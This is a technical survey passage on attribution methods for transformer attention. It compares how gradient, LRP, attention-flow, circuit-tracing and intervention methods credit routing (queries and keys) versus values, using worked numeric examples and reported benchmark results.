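Attention times gradient uses the derivative with respect to each attention weight, holding the others fixed. It therefore leaves out the effect of the softmax, where raising one token's weight lowers the others. The derivative with respect to a logit includes this effect.

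Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, interpret the product as a first-order Taylor approximation of the output. Following the earlier method Grad-SAM, they set negative gradients to zero and average over all layers and heads. They then compute Shapley values from the resulting matrix. In the first of their three versions, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of those tokens' entries in the row of the classification token, a special token whose final vector is passed to the classifier. Each token adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added, so its Shapley value equals its entry in that row.

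The best-known methods of this kind are two by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, both published in 2021. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, first posted the one that also uses LRP. Their LRP rules assign relevance $R^{(l)}$ to the attention weights of each layer, and the method multiplies it by the gradient:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)})^+\big].$$

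Here $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads and the plus sign replaces negative entries with zero. Multiplying these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, gives a relevance map. For a classifier, the scores are in the row of the classification token.

The second method drops the relevance and uses the attention weights themselves. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, give its formula as

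$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(l)})^+\odot A^{(l)}\big].$$

The table shows the scores for the running example with three pairs of values and the attention weights fixed at 0.75 and 0.25. It leaves out the identity term, and only the signs and proportions are comparable between rows.

| Score | Values 4, 0 | Values 0, 4 | Values 4, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 |
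| Norm-based | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Relevance × gradient, positive part | 6, 0 | 0, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 3, −1 | −3, 1 | 6, −2 |

In the last column, the method with LRP gives token 2 a positive score although the token lowers the output. Chefer and colleagues normalize the relevance so that half of it goes to the attention weights, which gives token 2's weight a relevance of −0.5. The weight's gradient is −4, so the product of the two is +2, and removing negative entries leaves it in place. This won't happen everywhere in a deep network, because the relevance and the gradient can have different signs there, but the simpler method avoids the problem altogether.

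Cui and colleagues used a vision transformer to compare discarding negative gradients with keeping the signs and with taking absolute values. Absolute gradients highlighted objects but couldn't distinguish classes. Signed gradients worked well on images of two animals, where the second animal received negative scores, but produced poor maps for images with only one class. They judged these maps by eye, so the comparison shows what can go wrong more than which choice is best.

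Averaging over heads also discards information. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) modify the method with LRP by keeping only heads that track grammatical relations or fixed relative positions. They report gains of more than 3.56% on perturbation measures for text classification. They choose the heads using statistics over a dataset rather than the prediction being explained.

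### Maximum flow on a weighted matrix

Attention flow can use the same corrections. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, set the capacities of the pipes to the attention weights, their positive gradients, or the positive part of attention times gradient, each averaged over heads. They connect all final positions to one source and all input tokens to one target, then compute a single maximum flow. A token's score is the flow that passes through it. In the running example, the second and third choices give token 2 a capacity of zero, so it receives no flow.

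A maximum flow may not be unique. Suppose two tokens can each pass 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. The maximum is 0.5, but any division between the two tokens achieves it, so the scores depend on which solution the software finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that multiple solutions are frequent in practice. They add a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a flow approaches its capacity or zero. The problem then has one solution, which in this example gives each token 0.25.

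They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values and satisfy the usual axioms, including efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total payoff. But the payoff in this game is the flow through the graph, not the model's output, so the proof doesn't establish that the scores explain the prediction. Whether they do depends on how well the capacities describe the network. In their text classification benchmarks, one variant outperformed existing methods in most settings.

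### Does value information improve the scores?

*Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) adds value and gradient information to rollout in two steps. RhythmFormer is a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from small changes in skin color in a video of their face. Chen and Nordling therefore measured what share of the attribution fell on skin, using 141 clips of 12 people.

| Method | Median share on skin |
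|---|---|
| Plain rollout | 0.57 |
| Rollout with value weighting | 0.68 |
| Value weighting and gradient mask | 0.83 |

The value weighting multiplies each token's attention by the factor by which the value and output matrices stretch or shrink its vector. The gradient mask then multiplies the result by the positive gradient of the last layer's attention, averaged between a uniform video and the actual one. Every clip improved at both steps. (A second table gives the gain from value weighting as 0.15 instead of 0.11, perhaps because it takes the median of the gains in individual clips.)

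A map can highlight skin without showing what the model used, so Chen and Nordling also checked whether hiding higher-scoring regions changed the predicted pulse signal more. On their scale from −1 to 1, the median was 0.85 for both raw attention and rollout and 0.92 for the full method. They didn't report this measure for value weighting alone. The study supports the full method on one model and one dataset, but only the skin measure provides evidence that value weighting helps by itself.

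Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, found no benefit from value lengths, though in a different kind of score. They studied left-to-right language models, where rollout has the further problem that an early token can reach the last position by far more paths than a late one. With 28 layers, the second-to-last token has 28 such paths, while a token 100 places before the last has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that both of their methods would favor early tokens in such models.

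RIFT takes the same matrices $\hat A^{(l)}$ as rollout but uses only the best path through them. It assigns each connection a resistance of 1 divided by its weight and finds the path with the lowest total resistance. The score is 1 divided by that total, so one weak connection is enough to give a path a low score. For the single layer of the running example, the resistances are $1/0.375 = 2.67$ and $1/0.125 = 8$, so the scores are 0.375 and 0.125, in the same ratio as raw attention.

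Jin and colleagues tested the method on 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. In each prompt they replaced 12 tokens in turn, twice each, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.52 to 0.68 for RIFT, depending on the dataset, and never more than 0.37 for rollout. Attention flow ranked tokens almost entirely by position, from earliest to latest, in 383 of the 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models.

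When Jin and colleagues weighted the connections by the lengths of the value vectors, the correlations on synthetic retrieval tasks stayed about the same, between 0.51 and 0.62. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlations fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.65 for the other. These results don't contradict the RhythmFormer result, because Jin and colleagues didn't add value lengths to rollout itself.

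Their tasks also favor attention weights. The models had to look up a letter or copy a word from the prompt, so the last position had to attend to the answer's position. On the synthetic tasks, marking the tokens of the relevant records gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A task in which some tokens attract attention without contributing content would be a harder test of scores that ignore the values.

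### Missing signs, queries and keys

Raw attention, rollout, norm-based scores, RIFT and both of Chefer and colleagues' methods produce only nonnegative scores, so none of them can give token 2 its leave-one-out score of −1. Raw attention gives the token a positive score because it receives attention, and the scores that include values give it zero. Keeping the gradients' signs wouldn't help here, because the derivative with respect to token 2's weight is also zero.

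These scores also don't explain how the attention weights came about. In the running example, rollout gives the query position 0.5, but that number comes entirely from the identity term and doesn't depend on the query. The keys get no scores of their own either, because every method in this group starts from attention weights that have already been computed.

The gradient-based methods pick up some routing effects from later layers. The downstream gradient runs through the queries and keys of every later layer, so a token's content can get credit for changing where those layers attend. It gets no credit for changing the attention weights in the matrix the method is scoring.

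## Explaining why attention went where it did

An attention logit is easier to explain than a head's output because it is the product of a query and a key, so it splits exactly into contributions from pairs of components, one on the query side and one on the key side. Anthropic added this kind of explanation to its circuit-tracing method in 2025 because graphs with frozen attention weights had left out the main step in many prompts. But explaining the logit doesn't show how much the routing mattered to the prediction. Methods that pass credit from the prediction into queries and keys give widely different answers. When the softmax in the running example is saturated, their scores for the query range from 0.0005 to 2.

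### Pairs of components

The vector at each position is a sum, because every layer adds its result to the residual stream. Write the vector at the query position as $x_j = \sum_a u_a$ and the vector at the source position as $x_i = \sum_b w_b$. With $W_{QK}$ again standing for the query and key matrices combined, including the scaling factor, the logit is

$$Z_{ji} = x_j^\top W_{QK}\,x_i = \sum_a\sum_b u_a^\top W_{QK}\,w_b.$$

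Each term belongs to one pair of components, and together the terms add up to the logit. (Biases count as components of their own, and layer normalization has to act as a fixed rescaling.)

Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary". The query position is the second "Mary", and token 1 of the running example is "Sue", whose logit is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Each vector has two components. The pair contributions in this table are invented.

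| | Key: "follows Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Query: "name of an aunt"** | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Sum** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Removing the aunt component from the key lowers the logit by 0.5, and removing it from the query lowers the logit by 0.3. Removing both lowers it by only 0.4, rather than 0.8, because each separate figure includes the 0.4 that the two components produce together. Scoring the four components by their row and column sums would give a total of 2.2, with every product counted twice. Scoring pairs avoids this because the 0.4 doesn't have to be divided between the two components.

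The decomposition is exact for the logit but not for the attention weight. Token 2 has a key of 0, so all its terms are 0, but the softmax still gives it a quarter of the attention. A term that is the same for every source token has no effect on the weights at all, however large it is. One can remove such terms by comparing two source tokens, because

$$\ln\frac{A_{ji}}{A_{jk}} = Z_{ji} - Z_{jk}.$$

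Subtracting the decomposition of token $k$'s attention score from that of token $i$'s explains exactly why the head attended more to $i$ than to $k$, and cancels any constant offset in the keys.

The number of pairs is a practical problem, because with 100 components on each side, a single head has 10,000 terms for each query and source position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few low-rank subspaces instead. A head attends strongly when features of the query and the key align within one of these subspaces.

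### Circuit tracing with frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map the computation behind a single prediction as a graph. They replace the feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a network trained to give the same outputs with only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to concepts people can recognize. Each edge measures how much one feature contributes to the input of a later one.

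The edges are calculated with the attention weights and normalization denominators held constant, as in CP-LRP. This makes the connections between features linear, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Every edge therefore has a clear meaning, but the graph contains only the value path.

For some prompts, the value path is less interesting than the attention weights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" in the first sentence to the output, so it attributes the output to that earlier word. It doesn't show that the model found the name by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

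A word can also be nearly absent from the explanation. In another example, a smaller model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has minimal influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, make the same choice for diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. They fix the attention weights at their values for the given prompt and denoising step. Their graphs can trace a feature of the image back to a word in the prompt, but they don't show why that part of the image attended to that word. This omission matters in FLUX.1 because, in the part of the network under study, text and image tokens have separate feed-forward layers and exchange information only through joint attention.

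### Adding the queries and keys to the graph

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain the attention weights themselves. They train sparse autoencoders, which represent a vector as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream at every layer. They then split each attention logit into terms, one for each pair of query-side and key-side features, and list the largest terms.

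One also has to know which heads to examine. The researchers therefore divide each edge among the heads that carry it. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with $a_t$ and $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_{VO}^{(h)}\,v_s\big)\,A^{(h)}_{ts},$$

where $A^{(h)}_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. This works only between adjacent layers. Over longer distances, the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially. The price is that edges through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

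In the extended method, the edges follow the value path, and the pairs of features explain the attention weights on it. The method never combines the value and attention-weight paths into one score per token, so it doesn't need a rule for dividing the 3 in the running example, but it can't determine how much of the 3 came from routing.

The clearest example of what the frozen graph missed is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but answers "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Tracing backward from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the word "banana", mostly through generic features for nouns. These inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

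A group of heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carries the edge in the yellow prompt, and a group of discordance heads carries it in the red prompt. Pairing "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raises the attention logits of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite. So the model's judgment of the statement depends largely on which heads attend to "banana", and an explanation with frozen attention weights doesn't account for why they do.

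To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also appear to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that retrieve the name match on both names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the query-key calculation of selected heads, roughly 3–10% of the total. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They hypothesize that it takes so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

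The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt gave a pattern like the invented table. "Mary" interacted with "token after Mary", the two aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, and the cross terms were weak. Several other pairs also contributed, so two components per side is a large simplification.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they explain the logits but not the competition between them. To find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere, a person has to look through the negative terms and the terms for other source positions. The sparse autoencoders also leave reconstruction errors. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the right option through a "correct answer" feature on the key side, but error terms hid most of how the model had computed that feature.

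### Weighting the query, key and value paths

Layer-wise Target Propagation combines the value, query and key paths into one score. By default, Jantsch and colleagues give the value path a weight of 0.5 and the query and key paths 0.25 each. Within a head, this gives the same scores as AttnLRP, because both methods use the same derivative of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues treated the attention weights as adjustable, which let them measure the effect of the routing paths. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ranked the words of IMDB film reviews. They also ranked attention heads and feed-forward neurons on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. For example, "Alice met Bob, and Bob handed the keys to" should end with "Alice".

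The first test zeroed the highest-ranked items and measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained. The second kept only the highest-ranked items and measured the same thing. The score is the area under the second test's curve minus the area under the first's.

| Weight on the value path | IMDB, words | IOI, heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78 | 54.07 |
| 0.2 | 26.74 | 60.52 |
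| 0.5 | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 1 | 28.37 | 29.14 |

Including the queries and keys helped in both tasks, and much more for internal components than for words. For words, ignoring the values entirely was far worse than ignoring the queries and keys. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 small helps explain the IOI result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) found that some heads detect the repeated name and write a signal into the values of suppression heads, which then change the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. An attribution that follows only values can't trace that effect on the queries.

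The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the routing path, though. Raising the value weight from 0.5 to 1 also doubles the credit that values receive relative to the residual stream, so part of the difference could come from that. The balanced setting scored 38.26 on IMDB in the sweep but 30.17 in the main comparison of methods, a gap nearly as large as the one between balanced and value-only weights. Jantsch and colleagues also report results from a single run.

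In the main comparison, their method had the best total score on Llama-3.1 for film reviews, factual statements and reading comprehension. Its lead over averaged attention weights on reading comprehension was small (74.78 to 72.40), and averaged attention weights did better on film reviews with Llama-2 (31.85 to 26.32). The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or CP-LRP. The sweep is therefore the best evidence for crediting queries and keys, despite its weaknesses.

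### Equal thirds without a softmax derivative

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose UNPACK, a method that credits queries and keys without differentiating the softmax. They treat both attention heads and feed-forward layers as lookups, which use scores to select among values, and trace credit backward through the resulting graph.

At each attention head, UNPACK first divides the credit among the source tokens according to their weighted values, as the value-only rule does. It then splits each token's share equally among the value, the key and the query. The value's third goes to the earlier components that produced the value, and the other two thirds go to the components that produced the attention logit. In the running example, token 1 receives 3 units of credit in the first step, so its value, its key and the query receive 1 each.

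The total is 3, as it should be, and saturation isn't a problem. If the key of token 1 rises to 10, the output is nearly 4 and the query receives 1.33. But UNPACK always assigns two thirds of the credit to routing, whether or not the routing mattered. If both tokens had the value 4, changing the attention couldn't affect the output, but UNPACK would still assign a third of token 1's credit to the query.

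Token 2 gets no credit because its value contributes nothing in the first step. UNPACK explains how the head selected the content it used. Like the value-only rule, UNPACK doesn't credit a token for drawing attention away from others.

A floor on the denominators keeps credit from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but it can break conservation. For example, with values of 4 and −4, the output is 2, but only 1.25 of credit would pass back through the head.

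To check the query and key branches, Chen and colleagues compared them with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Across 100 prompts, they ranked the earlier heads that feed the name-copying heads, leaving out the first layer. The heads that suppress the repeated name had a median rank of 1 on the query side of the name-copying heads and appeared every time, while on the key side they had a median rank of 10 and appeared 48% of the time. The method recovered both the connection that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention and the branch it uses.

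First-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the IOI task. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that these components behave like a bias term. How UNPACK divides a logit may contribute to this, since a component that adds the same amount to every logit receives credit without changing the attention weights.

They also ranked the tokens of 300 ordinary sentences and zeroed them from highest rank to lowest and in reverse, as in a perturbation curve. The table's third column comes from a separate test of suppression on indirect object identification (IOI).

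| Method | Area between the curves | Suppression of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 1.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 0.67 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | undefined |

We can learn little about the query and key branches from the first result, because Information Flow Routes, which tracks only the content that moves between positions, did practically as well as UNPACK.

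The suppression test is more relevant. It measures how much credit the second "Bob" gets for predicting "Bob". Chen and colleagues compared this with prompts that use three different names, where the model has no repeated name to suppress. A score of 0 means that the second "Bob" keeps all the credit a name normally gets for predicting itself, and a score of 1 means that it gets no more than it would for predicting an unrelated name. CP-LRP detected the least suppression, which fits its lack of a routing path. It still detected a good deal, probably because the frozen attention weights already reflect the suppression. This score has no correct value, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that a higher score means a better method.

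### Recomputing the softmax

Neither approach is satisfactory for a saturated head. Layer-wise Target Propagation and AttnLRP assign almost no attribution to the query, and UNPACK assigns it a fixed share. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) replaces the derivative of the softmax with an actual change in the attention weights.

In activation patching, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from another prompt and run the model again. Attribution patching estimates the effect without the extra run by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. If the activation is a query or key in a saturated head, the gradient is nearly zero and the estimate misses the effect.

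The correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only after that point. For a query that changes from $Q$ to $Q'$, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i \big(A_i(Q') - A_i(Q)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_i}.$$

In the running example with a key of 10, setting the query to 0 lowers the first weight from nearly 1 to 0.5. The derivative of the output with respect to that weight is the value 4, and token 2 contributes nothing because its value is 0. Multiplying the change in weight by 4 correctly estimates that the output falls by 2.000, whereas the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 0.002.

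Patching a key changes one logit in each row, so the other weights keep their proportions. If the logit of token $i$ rises by $\delta$, its new weight $A_i'$ and the change in the output are

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i e^{\delta}}{1 - A_i + A_i e^{\delta}}, \qquad O' - O = \frac{A_i' - A_i}{1 - A_i}\,(V_i - O).$$

For a very small $\delta$, this reduces to the logit derivative $A_i(V_i - O)$ times $\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to $-\infty$, the new weight goes to 0 and the result is minus the leave-one-out score under masking. The gradient and leave-one-out are therefore limiting cases of the same formula. A finite change can produce the −1 for token 2.

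The next table compares the credit that the query receives. The last row is the fall in output when the query goes to 0.

| Method | Original example | Key of token 1 at 10 | Both values at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.824 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 0.206 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| UNPACK | 1 | 1.33 | at least 1 |
| Recomputed softmax | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only recomputing the softmax gives sensible results in all three cases, but it measures something narrower than the other methods do. It needs a replacement for the query or key, and the score depends on which replacement is used. The scores also don't add up to the output. Beyond the head, the estimate still relies on the ordinary gradient, so another saturated head on the way to the output can hide the effect.

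Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with uncorrected attribution patching for ranking heads and neurons, so their results don't show how it would compare with the corrected version. On factual statements with Llama-3.1, their method scored 123.50 and attribution patching scored 81.39. On IOI the scores were much closer, at 86.87 and 84.39.

### Relevance for position

Attention depends on the position of tokens as well as their content, and a transformer has to encode position explicitly. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to the positional encoding. Its method, PA-LRP, extends AttnLRP with rules for position.

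Some models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token embedding. With $E_i$ as the embedding, $P_i$ as the position vector and $z_i$ as their sum, the basic LRP rule gives the position

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

If a component is 3 in the embedding and 1 in the position vector, the position vector receives a quarter of that component's relevance. Attributing the output to the embedding alone discards that quarter. A learned position vector also enters the values, so it can receive relevance even under the value-only rule.

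Rotary encodings, which the Llama models use, are different. Each layer rotates every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, and their product then depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The layer doesn't rotate the values. Within a head, position therefore acts only through routing, and a rule that gives the queries and keys no relevance has none to give to position either. PA-LRP takes half the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries $\tilde Q_i$ and keys $\tilde K_i$ at each layer:

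$$R(P_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i).$$

If the running example had rotary encodings, the positions of the query and of token 1 would each receive 0.103. With a key of 10, both figures would be close to zero. The rule would likewise assign almost nothing to position in a head that always attends to the previous token with a weight near 1, even though that head's behavior depends entirely on position.

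The rotary rule also doesn't separate position from content, because it scores a token by the relevance of its queries and keys, whether the head matched them by position or by meaning. PA-LRP's "position only" results with Llama models are therefore better evidence about routing relevance in general than about position.

The table shows two experiments in which the researchers restored the most relevant words first. A higher activation score and a lower error are better.

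| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Activation score | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Squared error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | Activation score | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Squared error | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |

The relevance of queries and keys alone ranked words about as well as the full AttnLRP scores, and sometimes better. Combining the two usually gave a small gain. For Tiny-LLaMa, the reported 51.41% improvement in squared error matches the result for the position-only scores. The full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915, and did slightly worse than AttnLRP when the researchers pruned words instead of restoring them.

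Results on the vision transformer DeiT were also mixed. When the researchers removed the least relevant image patches first, PA-LRP preserved accuracy better than AttnLRP at all three model sizes, with the largest gain on the smallest model, from 43.8 to 50.1. They also removed the most relevant patches first, a test in which a better method makes accuracy fall faster and gives a smaller area under the curve. On the smallest model, the area was larger with PA-LRP (3.6) than with AttnLRP (2.8).

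Part of the gain may come from how PA-LRP adds up scores. It keeps a separate positional score for each layer and sums only the positive parts, so negative relevance in some layers can't cancel positive relevance in others. Without this step, the activation score for LLaMA 2-7B on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

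## Changing the routing or the values and measuring the effect

Researchers can also change the attention weights or the values inside a running model and measure the effect on the output, which requires no propagation rule. Such experiments show that routing alone can determine a prediction, and that many heads can use fixed attention weights with little loss in average performance. But they don't divide the output between the two paths, because the effect of changing both is usually not the sum of the separate effects.

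### The interaction between the two changes

Suppose a head has attention weights $A$ and values $V$ on one input, and $A' = A + \Delta A$ and $V' = V + \Delta V$ on another. Multiplying out gives

$$A'V' - AV = \underbrace{\Delta A\,V}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{A\,\Delta V}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\Delta A\,\Delta V}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

This is exact for changes of any size. The derivative of a head's output has no interaction term only because the product of two infinitesimal changes is negligible.

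Suppose that in the running example the weights change from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75) and the values from (4, 0) to (0, 4).

| Attention weights | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 4, 0 | 3 | |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 4, 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 4 | 3 | 0 |

Each change alone lowers the output by 2. Together they leave it at 3, so the interaction is +4.

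If the weights change first, the effect of routing is −2 and the effect of the values is +2. If the values change first, the signs are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives 0 for each, which adds up to the correct total but doesn't show that either change alone would remove two thirds of the output. Further experiments couldn't determine which of these answers is right, because the table already contains every output that could be measured.

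The three terms also depend on how one matches source tokens between the two inputs. If the head ignores position, the second input could be the first with its two tokens swapped. Matching them by position then gives −2, −2 and +4, while matching each token with itself gives zero for all three terms, because each token keeps its weight and value.

Some pairs of prompts avoid the problem. In a left-to-right model, two prompts that differ only at the end have identical vectors, and therefore identical keys and values, at all earlier positions. In the hypothetical prompt about Mary in Paris and John in Rome, changing the final name leaves $\Delta V$ at zero for both cities, so the head's switch from "Rome" to "Paris" is entirely a routing effect.

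### Zeroing a value and masking a token

Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes only the values. It sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and measures the cosine distance between the layer's old and new outputs at each position.

In the running example, zeroing the value of token 1 lowers the head's output by 3, and zeroing the value of token 2 changes nothing, which matches the value-only scores. Masking token 1 also lowers the output by 3, but under the identity this is a routing effect, because masking changes the weights and not the values. So $\Delta A\,V$ includes both the loss of a token's own content and the redistribution of its attention to other tokens. The two interventions have different effects only for token 2, where masking raises the output to 4.

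Value Zeroing measures the change in a whole layer's output, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network, so it covers more than the head's weighted sum. But cosine distance has no sign, and a large change in one layer's output needn't affect the final prediction. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement. If all the value vectors share a large common component, zeroing one removes that component along with whatever is specific to the token.

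### Fixed attention patterns

One can also remove a head's ability to route by giving it the same attention weights on every input. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained translation models whose self-attention had no queries or keys, though the values still depended on the sentence. Each head used a fixed bell curve centered on the previous, current or next token. A head centered on the current token gave it a weight of 0.40, each neighbor 0.24, and each token two places away 0.054.

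The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations. Cross-attention is the part through which the decoder reads the source sentence.

| Translation from English | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| German (WMT14) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
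| French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Replacing learned self-attention with fixed patterns lowered translation scores by about a point or less. Using fixed patterns for cross-attention as well lowered them by roughly 5 to 10 points, probably because the next source word to translate depends on the sentence, and a fixed pattern can only use position. The loss was largest for Japanese, whose word order is very different from English. A single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer recovered a good part of the loss.

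In their 2025 paper on LRP and leave-one-out, You and colleagues take this result as a sign that much of a transformer's predictive power is in its values and later layers. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because these models were trained without learned self-attention and the rest of the network adapted to its absence. The feed-forward layers apparently made up for part of what was missing. In models with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 3.2 points with fixed self-attention and by only 1.8 with learned self-attention.

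Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, started from models that had already learned to use attention. Their method, PAPA, replaces the input-dependent attention matrix of every head, or of a chosen subset, with that head's average matrix over unlabeled text. The resulting drop in performance on downstream tasks indicates how much the model used its attention mechanism.

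Li, Tai and colleagues (*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, 2026) cite PAPA as a case where fixed attention patterns did little harm, and apply the same idea to left-to-right language models. They rank heads by how much their attention patterns vary between inputs and freeze the least variable ones at a compact version of their average pattern. The values still depend on the input, and the value and output matrices can continue to train. In a model with 124 million parameters, freezing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 0.77%.

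The timing of the freeze mattered far more than this figure suggests.

| When a quarter of the heads was frozen | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| After 25–60% of training | 0.66–0.72% |
| After 75% of training | 0.94% |
| After all of it | 8.17% |

A model that keeps training after its routing is frozen learns not to rely on that routing. The last row is therefore the relevant one for determining what the original model relied on, and it shows a performance drop more than ten times that of an early freeze.

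A small rise in perplexity after freezing a head's routing does not imply that its values matter more than its routing. When Li and colleagues froze the routing of the least variable half of the heads, perplexity rose by 2.50%. When they deleted the same heads entirely, values included, it rose by 3.03%. After further training, the model could replace most of what these heads did through either routing or values. Freezing randomly chosen heads raised perplexity by 3.63%, more than deleting the least variable ones did, so the effect depends a good deal on which heads lose their routing.

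Li and colleagues also froze heads in Qwen3-4B without retraining. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points with 10% of heads frozen, 1.79 points with 20% and 4.79 points with 30%. At 30%, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 73.6% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but from 84.5% to 73.1% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The frozen heads were the ones with the most stable patterns, so the experiment provides little evidence about heads whose attention varies a lot.

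Freezing some heads can even improve performance on a task that requires routing. Li and colleagues trained small models to look up values in lists of 8 key-value pairs, then tested them on lists of 64. The model with a quarter of its heads frozen reached 54% accuracy, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. Retrieval still depended on the input, since the other three quarters of the heads were not frozen. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task gave no consistent benefit.

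### Average performance and a single prediction

These averages don't reliably show what caused a particular prediction. A head might attend to the previous token on 99 inputs out of 100 and to a name at the start of the text on the other one. A fixed attention pattern would reproduce the head's behavior almost perfectly on average, but the change in routing could still be the whole reason for the model's answer on that one input.

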